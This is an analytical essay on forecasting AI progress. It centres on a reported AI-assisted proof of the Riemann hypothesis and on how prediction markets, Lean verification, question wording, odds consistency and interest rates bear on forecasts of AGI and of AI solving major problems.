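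The ratio also depends on what must still happen before the AGI definition is met. For Metaculus's weak AGI question, somebody must, among other things, run a few neglected tests, and a mathematical proof hardly makes that more likely. Its stricter question requires AI to build a model car, and the proof is at best indirect evidence that AI will soon do so. A ratio of 2 therefore seems more reasonable for AI that can automate white-collar work than for either Metaculus question.

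### An early warning, or a talent for problems with checkable answers?

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the proof is a warning of dangerous AI. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he compares it to a private company announcing that it has made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Nobody can make a bomb directly from that uranium, but the same process may soon produce material for one. He thinks the methods behind the proof should make AI very good "at anything you can definitely test", which unfortunately includes improving AI.

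He also answers the objection that AI companies try many problems and announce only the successes. That could explain the earlier proofs, but for decades people had named the Riemann hypothesis more often than any other result as a warning sign. Naming it in advance makes the evidence stronger, because nobody could choose the test after seeing which problem AI had solved. But it doesn't show that those people were right about which abilities a proof would require.

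Häggström (2026) argues in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, the fields where AI has improved most, have much in common with AI research. He thinks AI could become good enough at AI research to start improving itself within months.

One reply is that the Riemann hypothesis may have been easier than people thought. Häggström quotes Nate Soares, who accepts this but suggests that finding far more efficient AI algorithms may also be "easier than expected". This is a good answer to anyone reassured by the first explanation, but its strength depends on whether the two problems are hard for the same reasons. A surprise in mathematics is relevant if AI research depends mainly on clever ideas, but much less so if the main limit is computing power for large experiments.

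Alexandr Wang goes further than Soares. Business Today's *'Superintelligence is...': Meta AI chief says atomic bomb discovery is 'homework problem'* reports his view that AI research is less intellectually demanding than proving the Riemann hypothesis, and that models are therefore intelligent enough to automate it. He thinks the remaining obstacles to outperforming people everywhere are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". But these obstacles can take up most of the time in a scientific project, and ranking tasks by intellectual difficulty can't show how quickly AI will overcome them.

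Understanding AI raises the possibility that this kind of intelligence doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. AI might then solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. One likely reason is that mathematics offers quick, repeatable feedback. The proof checker Lean can reject a faulty step within seconds or minutes, but nobody can rerun a wedding thousands of times to test different seating plans.

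The two views overlap more than they seem to, since Yudkowsky's claim is about things people can test. The main disagreement is over how much of AI research can be tested easily. Making a program run faster can, because a computer can measure the result at once. The design of the next large model is harder to test, since each attempt may take months and cost a great deal. But AI could start with the easily tested parts and use those gains to get better at the rest, so even if it is good only at checkable problems today, that wouldn't rule out rapid self-improvement later.

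On the evidence up to November, the proof supports a moderate update towards earlier AGI, probably closer to a ratio of 2 than to 10. Claude is a general-purpose model, so its success is more relevant to other work than a specialised theorem prover's would be. But Alpöge is an exceptional mathematician who directed much of the search. The attempt in August failed and the one in autumn succeeded, but it isn't clear how much of the difference came from a better model rather than from his guidance.

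Several observations in 2027 could help to separate the two views:

- **AI research.** Another doubling of the pace that METR measured at Anthropic, without a similar increase in computing power, would support Yudkowsky and Häggström. If the pace levelled off while AI kept proving famous theorems, the talent would look narrower.
- **Messy work.** If AI's progress on OpenAI's real research tasks began to catch up with benchmark trends, that would be evidence of a general ability, because this work often has no answer that a computer can check.
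- **Predictions about the physical world.** An AI might predict the properties of materials nobody has made, and laboratories could then test them. Consistent success at the first attempt would be hard to explain by skill at formal proof. The theoretical physics papers of November don't provide this kind of evidence.
- **Less expert guidance.** If mathematicians outside number theory could get comparable number theory proofs from the same model, its success would depend less on Alpöge than it now appears to.

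Solving another Millennium problem would be weaker evidence on this point, because Lean can check that mathematics too. The Yang–Mills mass gap could still show whether AI can solve a problem without an existing plan. OpenAI's existence proof built on Tadeusz Balaban's work from the 1980s, and the physicist Edward Witten says in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that ten Balabans would have completed the proof by the 1990s. He sees no similar starting point for the mass gap and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off". If AI solved it in 2027, it would be harder to argue that these systems mainly supply enormous amounts of labour for ideas people already had.

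## When does a scientific problem count as solved by AI?

Specialists in computer-checked mathematics certified Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day of its release, but some forecasting questions about such a proof can't resolve for years, and others will resolve to "No". A forecaster could therefore have predicted the date of the proof exactly and still lost a bet on it.

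### The Riemann proof under five sets of rules

Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) asks when an AI will settle a Millennium problem by itself and have the result published in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal.

Manifold's *Will an AI model write the proof to the Riemann Hypothesis* required much less. An AI had to write out a proof by the end of 2025, but a person could have discovered it. The market's creator confirmed that a model trained to repeat a published proof word for word would count. The Clay Mathematics Institute still had to accept the proof as valid.

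In another Manifold market, traders bet on whether people, an AI model or both together will produce the first verified proof, which must be published in a prestigious journal. Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* depends on who first makes a valid proof public. Kalshi's contract on the next Millennium Prize pays out only if the Clay Institute officially announces an award, according to Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?*

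| Question | Does the Riemann proof count? | Date under the rules | What is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, AI "operating independently" | Probably not, because Alpöge guided the work | If it counts, probably the day a journal publishes it | How much guidance "independently" allows |
| Manifold, AI can "write" the proof | No, because it missed the deadline; with a later deadline, yes | Late 2028 at the earliest, when Clay could first accept it | Whether Clay must decide before the deadline |
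| Manifold, human, AI or joint work | Yes, as joint work, if a journal publishes it in time | Journal publication, probably 2027 or later | Whether "by 2028" includes 2028; whether another proof passes peer review first |
| Manifold, OpenAI first | It resolves the market to "No" | 20 November 2026 | Very little |
| Kalshi contract, next Millennium Prize | Only if Clay awards the prize for it | Late 2028 at the earliest | Whether Clay will reward work that AI largely did |

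The other proof in the third row is by Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome who worked on it for almost 12 years without AI. He released an incomplete draft of more than 900 pages on the same day as Alpöge. A news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann hypothesis been solved?* says his former thesis adviser finds it credible, though Masullo says it isn't fit for submission. Alpöge has not written a conventional paper, so if Masullo finishes his and a journal accepts it first, the market could resolve to "Pure Human Effort", even though Alpöge's proof was public and certified long before.

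To avoid such surprises, the wording has to specify what the solver must prove, who or what must prove it, who certifies the proof, and which date counts.

### The exact claim

A famous problem can have several parts or versions. OpenAI's Yang–Mills result covers existence but not the mass gap (the claim that the theory predicts no massless particles). Mint reports that a committee of five outside physicists convened by OpenAI said on 10 November that it was satisfied with the existence part. The physicists had checked that the Lean code matched the problem, but they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which was still secret.

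A question about whether AI has solved the Yang–Mills problem should therefore stay open. Only a complete solution to the official problem is eligible for the prize under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022). But a question about whether AI has made "major progress" on a Millennium problem could already resolve to "Yes".

OpenAI's proof for the Navier–Stokes problem relies on an outside force, which the official problem allows. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that on 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, posted a paper claiming that the flow can break down without such a force. They had not yet released a data file that others need to check a key step, so a question about the unforced version would still be open.

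Kalshi's contract generally requires a positive proof and excludes disproofs. For Navier–Stokes, Clay accepts an answer in either direction, so it could award the prize for showing that a smooth flow breaks down, and traders could still argue about whether the contract should pay.

The Riemann hypothesis is simpler. Mathlib, the main library of mathematics written in Lean, already contained a formal statement of it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described that statement more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit Alpöge's argument. His method also proves a generalised version, but only for the family of Dirichlet L-functions, so a question about "the generalised Riemann hypothesis" would have to specify the family.

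### Shared authorship

Alpöge's note, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, partly explains who did what. Alpöge thought of combining two techniques that worked in a simpler setting, and he found a similar setting for the Riemann hypothesis. Claude then made dozens of advances that amazed him. According to Hindustan Times, Alpöge admitted that he had not mastered all the mathematics and that his description of Claude's parts "might make zero sense".

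Brian Conrey, a leading specialist on the hypothesis, said in Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* that he didn't think any human was about to find this proof. If he is right, Alpöge needed Claude to find it, but it is harder to say whether Claude could have found it without Alpöge. Researchers could test this by giving the same model only the statement of the hypothesis, with no access to the proof or to Alpöge's ideas, and seeing how far it gets.

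Under the rules of Manifold's three-way market, this is clearly joint work, because both sides made substantial contributions. The market's prices from February 2026 are harder to interpret than they look. "No proof" was at 75%, but the rules say that the market resolves to "N/A" if nobody produces a proof, which on Manifold means that everyone gets their mana back. Someone who bought "No proof" could therefore lose their stake or recover it, but never win anything. The prices of the other answers are more useful as odds *given* a proof. They were 20% for joint work, 3% for an AI model and 1.7% for people alone, so joint work had

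20 ÷ (20 + 3 + 1.7) ≈ 81%.

On that reading, traders were confident about who would find a proof, and the 75% says little about whether anyone would.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof comes closer to meeting Metaculus's "operating independently" condition, since thousands of agents worked on it for days, but people chose the problem and set up the agents. If choosing the problem counts as guidance, no AI will qualify until it picks its own research topics. Buckmaster has also questioned whether OpenAI drew on unpublished work by him and Alpöge, and OpenAI denies that it did. If their ideas did reach the agents, the proof is less independent than it appears, even if nobody guided the agents directly.

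The Clay Institute has a similar problem with its prize. Under its rules, it can give the prize to one person or several, or to no one if it can't decide who deserves the credit. The rules don't cover a mathematician whose software found crucial steps. In early December, Globes reported that the institute was still discussing whether Alpöge was eligible. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules came from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026).

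### What a Lean check guarantees

A proof in Lean consists of definitions, a statement and a series of steps. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones and from a few basic axioms. If the kernel works properly and accepts the proof, the statement follows from the axioms. This is true whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, and even if nobody understands it.

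A proof that Lean accepts might not prove what people think it does. For example, Lean would accept a proof that every whole number that is both even and odd is the sum of two primes, which is true only because no such numbers exist. Somebody could also cheat by adding the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and "proving" it in one line. People therefore have to check the definitions and axioms before they can trust the result.

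The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how they checked Alpöge's 17 million lines of code. Experts had already examined Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement. Several checkers, some written in other programming languages, then accepted the proof. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, found that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms.

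Two of the checkers have formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, as long as ordinary set theory is sound. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* concludes that Alpöge's proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs. The theorem is therefore almost certainly true, although the checks don't help anyone understand why.

They would not show that a written version of the proof is correct either. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with a school-level example. They claimed that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and gave a wrong proof based on the factorisation

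(x − 1)(x + 1)².

The claim is true, but the correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked GPT-6 Astra to turn their argument into Lean, it corrected the mistake and returned a valid proof. Someone who saw only that the Lean code worked might have thought the original argument was right.

They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest result in the Lean code requires five and proves a weaker bound. Elsewhere, both the estimate and the argument for it differ. Such mismatches can arise because an AI translating a proof keeps revising the translation until Lean accepts it, and nothing in that process tests whether the reasoning has stayed the same.

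Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times, Anders Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The theorem is therefore probably correct, but the paper still needs peer review.

If a question requires journal publication, Lean's verification of a theorem may not settle it, because a journal could still reject the written proof. For the Riemann hypothesis, it's unclear which text a journal would publish. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, reports that one team compressed the code to about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. If that team wrote the first readable paper, a judge would have to decide whether the journal had published Claude's proof or the team's.

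Public announcements would be a much worse test. In 2018, the mathematician Michael Atiyah announced a five-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but other mathematicians did not accept it. A question that counted any announcement by a famous mathematician would have resolved eight years too early.

### How a waiting period changes the odds

The Riemann proof could be dated in several ways. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge made his discovery late on 15 November, five days before he released the proof. Journal publication might follow in 2027 or 2028, and a prize after that.

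Clay requires publication in a respected refereed journal, then at least two years of scrutiny, and general acceptance among mathematicians. It can relax its conditions for the journal if experts advise that a published solution is probably correct. Even if Clay counted Alpöge's website as a publication, the two years would not end before November 2028. A committee of at least three people would then examine the proof, with no fixed deadline. Grigori Perelman, the only person to have won a Millennium Prize, posted his first paper online in 2002, and Clay announced his award in March 2010, as Gazeta.ru's *Британский Перельман* (2018) recounts.

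To see what such a delay does to a forecast, suppose that in January 2027 a forecaster gives a 30% chance each year to an AI proof of another Millennium problem, as long as nobody has released one yet. Suppose also that publication takes a year, the waiting period takes two, and Clay then awards the prize immediately. The chance of an award by a given date is the chance that somebody releases a proof at least three years earlier:

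P(award by *t*) = P(release by *t* − 3 years).

| By the end of | Chance of a correct public proof | Chance of a prize for it |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 51% | 0% |
| 2030 | 76% | 30% |
| 2032 | 88% | 66% |
| 2035 | 96% | 88% |

The forecaster's view of AI is the same in both columns. The waiting period lowers the odds by 46 percentage points for 2030 but by only 8 for 2035.

In practice, the loss would be larger. If the total delay is equally likely to be three years or seven (roughly the length of Perelman's), the chance of a prize by 2035 falls from 88% to 70%. If there is also a one-in-five chance that Clay refuses to award the prize because of AI's role, the chance falls to 56%. A low price on a contract that requires an award is therefore weak evidence that traders doubt AI's mathematical ability.

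Manifold's market on OpenAI avoids most of this problem. The date of public release decides who was first, and if nobody is sure whether a proof from OpenAI is valid, the market's creator can postpone resolving the market until people have checked it. A correct forecast still counts as correct if the checking takes years.

### Fixed rules or a judge?

Fixed rules help only if their terms are clear. Steptoe's *It's Not on the House* describes how traders staked about $57 million on whether the rapper Cardi B would "perform" at the 2026 Super Bowl. She appeared briefly in the background of the half-time show without a microphone, and the platforms had to decide whether that counted as performing. "Operating independently" could be disputed in the same way.

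Rules can also refer to procedures that don't exist. Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* accepts either a peer-reviewed paper or a submission that Clay has officially accepted, but Clay doesn't take submissions. A Polymarket contract for 2025, copied in Struct's *Will a Millennium Prize Problem be solved before the end of 2025*, required Clay to announce, through an award "or otherwise", that one of the problems had been solved. Clay wrote in September 2026 that the Navier–Stokes problem had "apparently been settled". If the contract had still been open, traders could have argued about whether "apparently" met that condition.

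A judge can handle cases that nobody foresaw, such as a verified proof with no paper. But forecasters have to predict the judge's decision as well as the event. Clay is an extreme example, because it has sole discretion over its prizes, keeps its deliberations secret and doesn't have to explain its decisions.

For mathematics, fixed rules would probably work best for everything except authorship. A question could name a particular statement in Mathlib, require at least two independent checkers to accept a proof of it, and use the day the proof became public as the solution date. Under those rules, the Riemann hypothesis would have resolved to 20 November within a day or two. A separate question could ask a named panel how much people contributed, with answers ranging from "the AI received only the problem" to "people found the main ideas and the AI filled in details". The Riemann proof would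 fall between those two. Fixed rules wouldn't work for every problem, since Yang–Mills still needed physicists to judge whether the code described the right theory.

No equivalent of Lean exists outside mathematics. A question about an Alzheimer's drug could count a regulator's approval as proof of success, but it would also have to say whether the drug must stop the disease or only slow it. It would be harder to judge whether AI had solved the problem, because AI might choose the molecule while people design the trials. Approval would also come years after the discovery, but unlike Clay's waiting period for a proof that computers have already checked, those years would include the trials needed to find out whether the drug works.

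## Do the published odds agree with one another, and how accurate have they been?

Nobody can grade a forecast for 2035 yet, but anyone can check whether it contradicts another forecast. Three rules cover most cases:

- The chance that something happens by a deadline must not fall when the deadline moves later.
- An event can't be likelier than another event that it implies.
- A chain of estimates should give about the same odds for its last event as a direct forecast of that event.

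Published odds on AI have violated all three rules. When a set of figures violates a rule, at least one of them must be wrong, though the rule doesn't determine which. Figures that satisfy the rules can still all be wrong.

### Later deadlines

On 8 June 2026, Solflare listed Kalshi's prices for the next Millennium Prize award. The last column, calculated from those prices, gives the chance of an award in each period if there hasn't been one before it:

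| Award before | Price | Increase | Chance in that period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3% | 3 points | 3% |
| 2028 | 13% | 10 points | 10% |
| 2029 | 33% | 20 points | 23% |
| 2030 | 38% | 5 points | 7% |
| 2035 | 58% | 20 points | 32%, or 7–8% a year |

The prices rise with the deadline, as consistency requires. But they imply that an award is three times as likely in 2028 as in 2029, which is hard to justify. They also don't account for the Clay Institute's waiting period. An award before 2028 would normally need a solution published by the end of 2025, and in June 2026 nobody had published one that mathematicians accepted, so the 13% should have been close to zero. Some traders were probably betting on a solution and had overlooked how long the prize takes.

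Kalshi's odds on P versus NP are also in the right order up to 2028. In late November 2026, traders gave a 16% chance to an answer before 2027 and more than 50% to one before 2028. Mowshowitz complained that the odds for 2029, 2030 and 2035 were too low, though they could still be in the right order. Suppose the odds were 50% for 2028 and 55% for 2035. If the problem was still open at the start of 2028, it would have only a one-in-ten chance of being resolved over the next seven years. That makes sense only to someone who thinks a laboratory may already have a proof that, if it exists, will come out soon.

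If the later contract were cheaper, traders could profit without knowing any mathematics. Suppose "Yes" costs 50 cents for 2028 and 45 cents for 2030. A trader could buy "No" on 2028 and "Yes" on 2030 for a total of 95 cents. At least one of the two contracts pays a dollar whatever happens, and both pay if the answer comes in 2028 or 2029.

Surveys don't reward people in this way for spotting a contradiction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting catastrophic risks and trying to persuade each other. Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports a survey of the participants afterwards. One question asked for the chance of transformative AI by 2070, defined as a year in which world GDP exceeds 115% of its previous peak. Another asked for the chance of such a year by 2100, without mentioning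 AI.

| Group | "Transformative AI" by 2070 | The same growth by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.8% | 3% |
| All experts | 16% | 10% |
| Experts on the subject | 15% | 5% |

Every group gave the later deadline a lower probability. Both questions defined growth the same way, and 78 superforecasters answered both, so some of them must have contradicted themselves. They may have thought of a possibility when they read "transformative AI" that they overlooked when the question was only about GDP.

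The superforecasters gave AGI about a 21% chance by 2050 in the tournament but only 13% by 2070 in the survey. These answers are compatible because the survey covered a more demanding event. The tournament asked whether Nick Bostrom would say that AGI existed, whereas the survey required cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or a comparably profound change.

### Events that imply other events

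The chance that AI solves a Millennium problem can't be higher than the chance that one is solved at all. On 24 May 2025, Manifold's *Will at least one of the remaining Millenium Problems be solved* gave a 41% chance of any solution before 2030. On 12 July, its *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* gave a 55% chance of a solution by AI between 2025 and 2029. The two odds are inconsistent unless opinion changed a lot in those seven weeks or traders expected the Clay Institute, whose recognition the May market requires, to be slow to recognise a solution.

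Prices also differed between markets on the same day. AI's chance of solving a problem before 2030 was 55% in the Manifold market with 46 traders and 31% in another with 173. Part of the difference could come from the list of answers. The 55% market divides its probability among periods up to 2099 and leaves only 0.4% for "Other", so its prices are roughly the odds assuming that AI solves a problem this century.

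A third market makes that explanation less convincing. Manifold's *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* covers only the years to 2050, so its prices assume a solution by then. It gave 31% to 2025–2029. On the same assumption, the 55% market implies about

55 ÷ (55 + 35) ≈ 61%,

because it gave 35% to the years from 2030 to 2049. Two small groups of traders were therefore almost 30 points apart on nearly the same question.

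A trader could have bought "Yes" at 31 mana and "No" on the 55% answer at 45, spending 76 in total for a payout that should be at least 100. But the payout might take four and a half years, making the profit about 6% a year in play money. A large purchase would also move the prices, and the markets' creators might judge the same proof differently.

This rule applies only if one event implies the other. After the Riemann proof, The Algorithmic Bridge's *You Won’t Have Access to the AI Frontier for Much Longer* passed on rumours that AI laboratories had found ways to break important encryption. The Block's *AI math breakthroughs revive Bitcoin security fears, but practical threat remains unproven* (2026) reports that one cryptocurrency team urged users to leave an older system, partly because of unsubstantiated rumours about factoring large numbers. A fast way to factor would break a lot of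 encryption, but it wouldn't resolve P versus NP, because factoring could be easy even if the hardest NP problems are not. Anyone who bought P versus NP contracts because of a factoring rumour may therefore have bought the wrong contract. Analysts quoted by The Block say a proof that P and NP differ wouldn't make Bitcoin safe either, since somebody could still find a faster attack on its particular cryptography. Because a fast factoring method and a resolution of P versus NP don't imply each other, either could have the higher odds.

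### Superintelligence in 2029, Riemann in 2044

In summer 2025, the Metaculus median for weak AGI was April 2027, and the median on casens's question about the gap to superintelligence was 29.9 months. Adding them gives October 2029. If superintelligent AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis within a few months, a direct forecast of the proof should have had a median around 2030 or earlier. The median listed on casens's page about twin primes in November 2025 was April 2044, over 14 years after the chain's date. (With the late October figures for AGI and the gap, the chain gives June 2030, which still leaves almost 14 years.)

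Subtracting medians is only a rough test. Adding medians usually gives a date that is too early, and the probability in the direct forecast rose so slowly over time that a modest disagreement about probability became a difference of many years.

Comparing probabilities for the same date is better. The direct forecast gave the proof a 50% chance by April 2044. For the chain, four equally likely gaps between AGI and superintelligence of 4, 16, 60 and 600 months roughly match the July 2025 forecast. The three shorter gaps all end by April 2044 unless AGI arrives after April 2039, so the chance of superintelligence by April 2044 is about 75%, or slightly less if AGI could be very late. This still leaves a real disagreement of about 25 percentage points, especially as a proof could also come without superintelligence.

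Forecasters might have doubted that superintelligence would be enough. To see how much doubt the figures require, let *p* be the chance of a proof by April 2044 if superintelligence arrives by then, and suppose the chance is 10% if it doesn't. Then

0.75 × *p* + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.50,

so *p* is about 63%. Forecasters would have had to think that an AI at least as good as the best mathematicians would fail more than a third of the time, often with ten years or more to work on the problem. A few people may believe that, for instance because they think no proof exists, but it seems too pessimistic to explain the whole difference.

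The mix of forecasters is a better explanation. Only 65 people had forecast the Riemann hypothesis, compared with 320 for the gap and far more for weak AGI, and people interested in number theory may have thought less about AI. Some estimates were also old. The twin prime question closed in July 2025, but in November its page still showed an estimate of August 2042 from 29 forecasters.

The dates for other conjectures suggest that many forecasters weren't thinking about superintelligence. The median for the Collatz conjecture, a puzzle about a simple rule for generating whole numbers, was July 2055. The dates for all three problems were spread over 13 years, but they should have been close together if people expected superintelligence around 2030 to settle them all. People might have judged each problem by how long mathematicians had already struggled with it, which could also produce such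 a spread.

Medians can also hide agreement. On 14 October 2025, Manifold traders gave a Riemann proof by 2028 a total of 14%, which seems to clash with 2044. But Metaculus forecasters gave it 25% by June 2030. Spreading that evenly gives about 12% by the end of 2027, close to Manifold's figure. (That agreement may be luck, since Manifold's market had 20 traders and refunds everyone if no proof appears.)

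### What bends long-dated prices

Asking why nobody corrects such contradictions shows why prices for distant events are hard to interpret.

**Thin trading.** Asterisk examined 5,703 resolved markets on Kalshi and Polymarket that could have been useful to someone. Markets with more trading were more accurate only among those that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample. AI contracts often run for years, so more trading would probably make them more accurate, but many have very little. Kalshi's early COVID markets were also thinly traded, averaging about $8,000 each. One gave a 3% chance that German cases would reach a certain level. Omicron arrived a week later, and cases then passed that level.

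People also stay out of a market when they suspect that other traders know more. Patrick McKenzie, whose post about the P versus NP price Mowshowitz quotes, made no trades, partly because he didn't think his sources were better than those of the other buyers. Staying out is sensible if laboratory employees may know about an unpublished proof, but it removes sceptics who might have pushed the price back down.

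**Money locked up for years.** Suppose a contract settles in eight years, a trader thinks "Yes" has a 60% chance, and the same money could earn 5% a year elsewhere. The most the trader should pay for "Yes" is

0.60 ÷ 1.05⁸ ≈ 41 cents.

By the same calculation, the trader would pay at most 27 cents for "No", and so would buy it only if "Yes" cost more than 73 cents. If "Yes" costs between 41 and 73 cents, a trader who is sure of the 60% has no reason to trade, so the price could be far from 60 cents without anyone who holds that view correcting it. Interest paid on stakes narrows this range, but only if the platform pays about as much as the trader could earn elsewhere.

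The risk of catastrophe can push a market's price below the probability traders assign to an event, because a winning bet is worthless if nobody survives to collect it. Suppose transformative AI has a 40% chance of arriving by some deadline, and nobody survives in a quarter of those cases. Traders care only about the other 90% of futures. "Yes" wins in 30 of those 90 percentage points, so they should pay about 33 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the AI arrives. A bet on human extinction would have almost no value to a buyer, however likely extinction was. Extreme abundance would also lower the price of "yes" if an extra dollar mattered much less afterwards.

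**Fees.** The trade with the two P versus NP contracts made at least five cents. If each purchase cost two cents in fees, that minimum would fall to one cent, and the trader might have to wait years for it.

These distortions push prices in different directions. The risk of catastrophe lowers the price of a contract that pays out if transformative AI arrives. Having to lock up money can keep the price of a nearly impossible event above zero, because few people will tie up 97 cents for a long time to earn three cents. A small difference between the prices of two long-term contracts therefore means little, and even a large one may reflect traders' costs more than their beliefs.

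### What a conditional market can't show

A conditional market prices one event on the assumption that another happens. Suppose traders bet on whether AGI will arrive before 2035 if the United States and China sign a treaty to slow AI. If they sign, a "Yes" share pays a dollar if AGI arrives before 2035 and nothing otherwise. If they don't sign, the platform cancels the bets and returns the money. Traders can ignore the cases where they get a refund, so the price should be near P(AGI before 2035 | treaty).

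Refunds also make such markets unattractive to traders. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* asked two AI forecasting systems for the chance of a treaty of this kind, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. The systems gave 1% and 2.2%. At those odds, traders would have about a 98% chance of getting their stakes back with no profit, possibly after years.

Even a perfect price wouldn't show what the treaty does. Suppose AGI is equally likely to be technically close or far away, and governments are more willing to sign when it looks close:

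| | AGI is close | AGI is far away |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a treaty | 40% | 5% |
| AGI before 2035 with a treaty | 60% | 5% |
| AGI before 2035 without one | 90% | 10% |

In this invented example, the treaty makes early AGI less likely in both columns. But if governments sign, there is an 89% chance that AGI is close, and if they don't, the chance is only 39%. The conditional odds are

- with a treaty: 0.89 × 60% + 0.11 × 5% ≈ 54%
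- without a treaty: 0.39 × 90% + 0.61 × 10% ≈ 41%.

These prices are correct, but they combine the treaty's effect with what signing it reveals about the state of AI, so they don't show that a treaty to slow AI would speed it up. If governments decided by lottery whether to sign, signing would reveal nothing and the difference between the prices would measure the treaty's effect, but no government will do that.

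Astral Codex Ten suggests asking AI forecasters directly for the treaty's causal effect, since they don't need a contract that somebody can settle. That may produce a sensible answer, but nobody can later observe what would have happened without the treaty, so there is no way to build up a record of how accurate such answers are.

### Choosing questions with conditional trees

In *Conditional Trees* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute used conditional probabilities to find questions about the next few years whose answers would change people's minds about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Its researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters about what would change their views, and wrote 75 questions based on the interviews. Eight superforecasters then estimated the risk of extinction given each possible answer to these questions.

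A simplified example shows how to compare two questions. Suppose a forecaster puts the distant risk at 10%:

| | Chance of "yes" | Risk if "yes" | Risk if "no" | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 20% | 30% | 5% | 8 points |
| Question B | 50% | 11% | 9% | 1 point |

Question A is more useful, although its answer will probably be "no". The risks after "yes" and "no", weighted by the chance of each answer, must average to the original 10%, which also provides a consistency check on the table. For Question A, 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%.

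By the institute's own measure, questions from the interviews that would resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting platforms. This supports the complaint that platforms ask the wrong questions about AI. But only eight people judged how informative the questions were, and they were predicting how the answers would change their minds. People may react differently when they see the actual answers.

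For dates, forecasters could use the same method to look for events that would shift a forecast of transformative AI in 2035. A change in an index of benchmark scores might shift it very little, while a large company handing whole departments over to AI might shift it a lot.

### What interest rates might imply

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that the bond market contains a forecast of transformative AI. If people expect to be much richer soon, they have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. If they expect to die soon, they also have less reason to save. Either belief should raise real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. A standard approximation is

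*r* = *ρ* + *θ* × *g* + *δ*.

Here *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is the expected growth of consumption per person, *θ* is how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, and *δ* is the yearly risk of human extinction. With *ρ* at 1%, *θ* at 1, growth of 2% and no extinction risk, the rate is 3%. Growth of 30% would raise it to 31%, and a 10% yearly extinction risk with growth still at 2% would raise it to 13%.

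Investors don't need to be certain. If next year has a 20% chance of 30% growth and otherwise has 2% growth, the one-year rate satisfies

1 + *r* = 1.01 ÷ (0.2/1.30 + 0.8/1.02) ≈ 1.077.

That is a rate of almost 8%, well above the 3% without AI. A thirty-year rate reflects the whole period, so transformative AI arriving halfway through should still raise it noticeably. When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish published their argument, the thirty-year real rate in the United States was below 2%. They concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI soon, so anyone who did expect it had to believe the market was wrong.

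One criticism is that people who expect transformative AI may not have enough money to move a market this large. The Algorithmic Bridge says that Nate Soares and Daniel Kokotajlo don't contribute to their retirement accounts, which is the behaviour the theory predicts. But world interest rates won't change until a very large number of savers do the same. Professional investors could bet that rates will rise, but they might have to wait years for others to agree, and if extinction followed, they would have little time to use the profit.

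Another criticism is that the formula treats everyone as one average person. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs and enrich the owners of capital may save more now, which lowers rates. People might also want to own shares or land before the change if they expect wealth to matter more afterwards. Rates could then be low even if many people expected transformative AI.

Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) that long-term US bond yields typically fell around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. In a simple version of the theory, this means that investors lowered their expectations of growth or of extreme outcomes. Impressive new models seem unlikely to have that effect, so this version may leave out something important.

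The argument is useful against the claim that everyone with money at stake already expects transformative AI. It is weaker evidence about when transformative AI will arrive, because interest rates reflect beliefs about growth, death, inequality and much else, and bond investors have no known record of forecasting AI well.

### How accurate have the forecasts been?

The longest public record is of how the two Metaculus median dates for AGI have moved. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, wrote in 2025 that the median date for general AI had been about 50 years away in 2020.

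| Date of forecast | Weak AGI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
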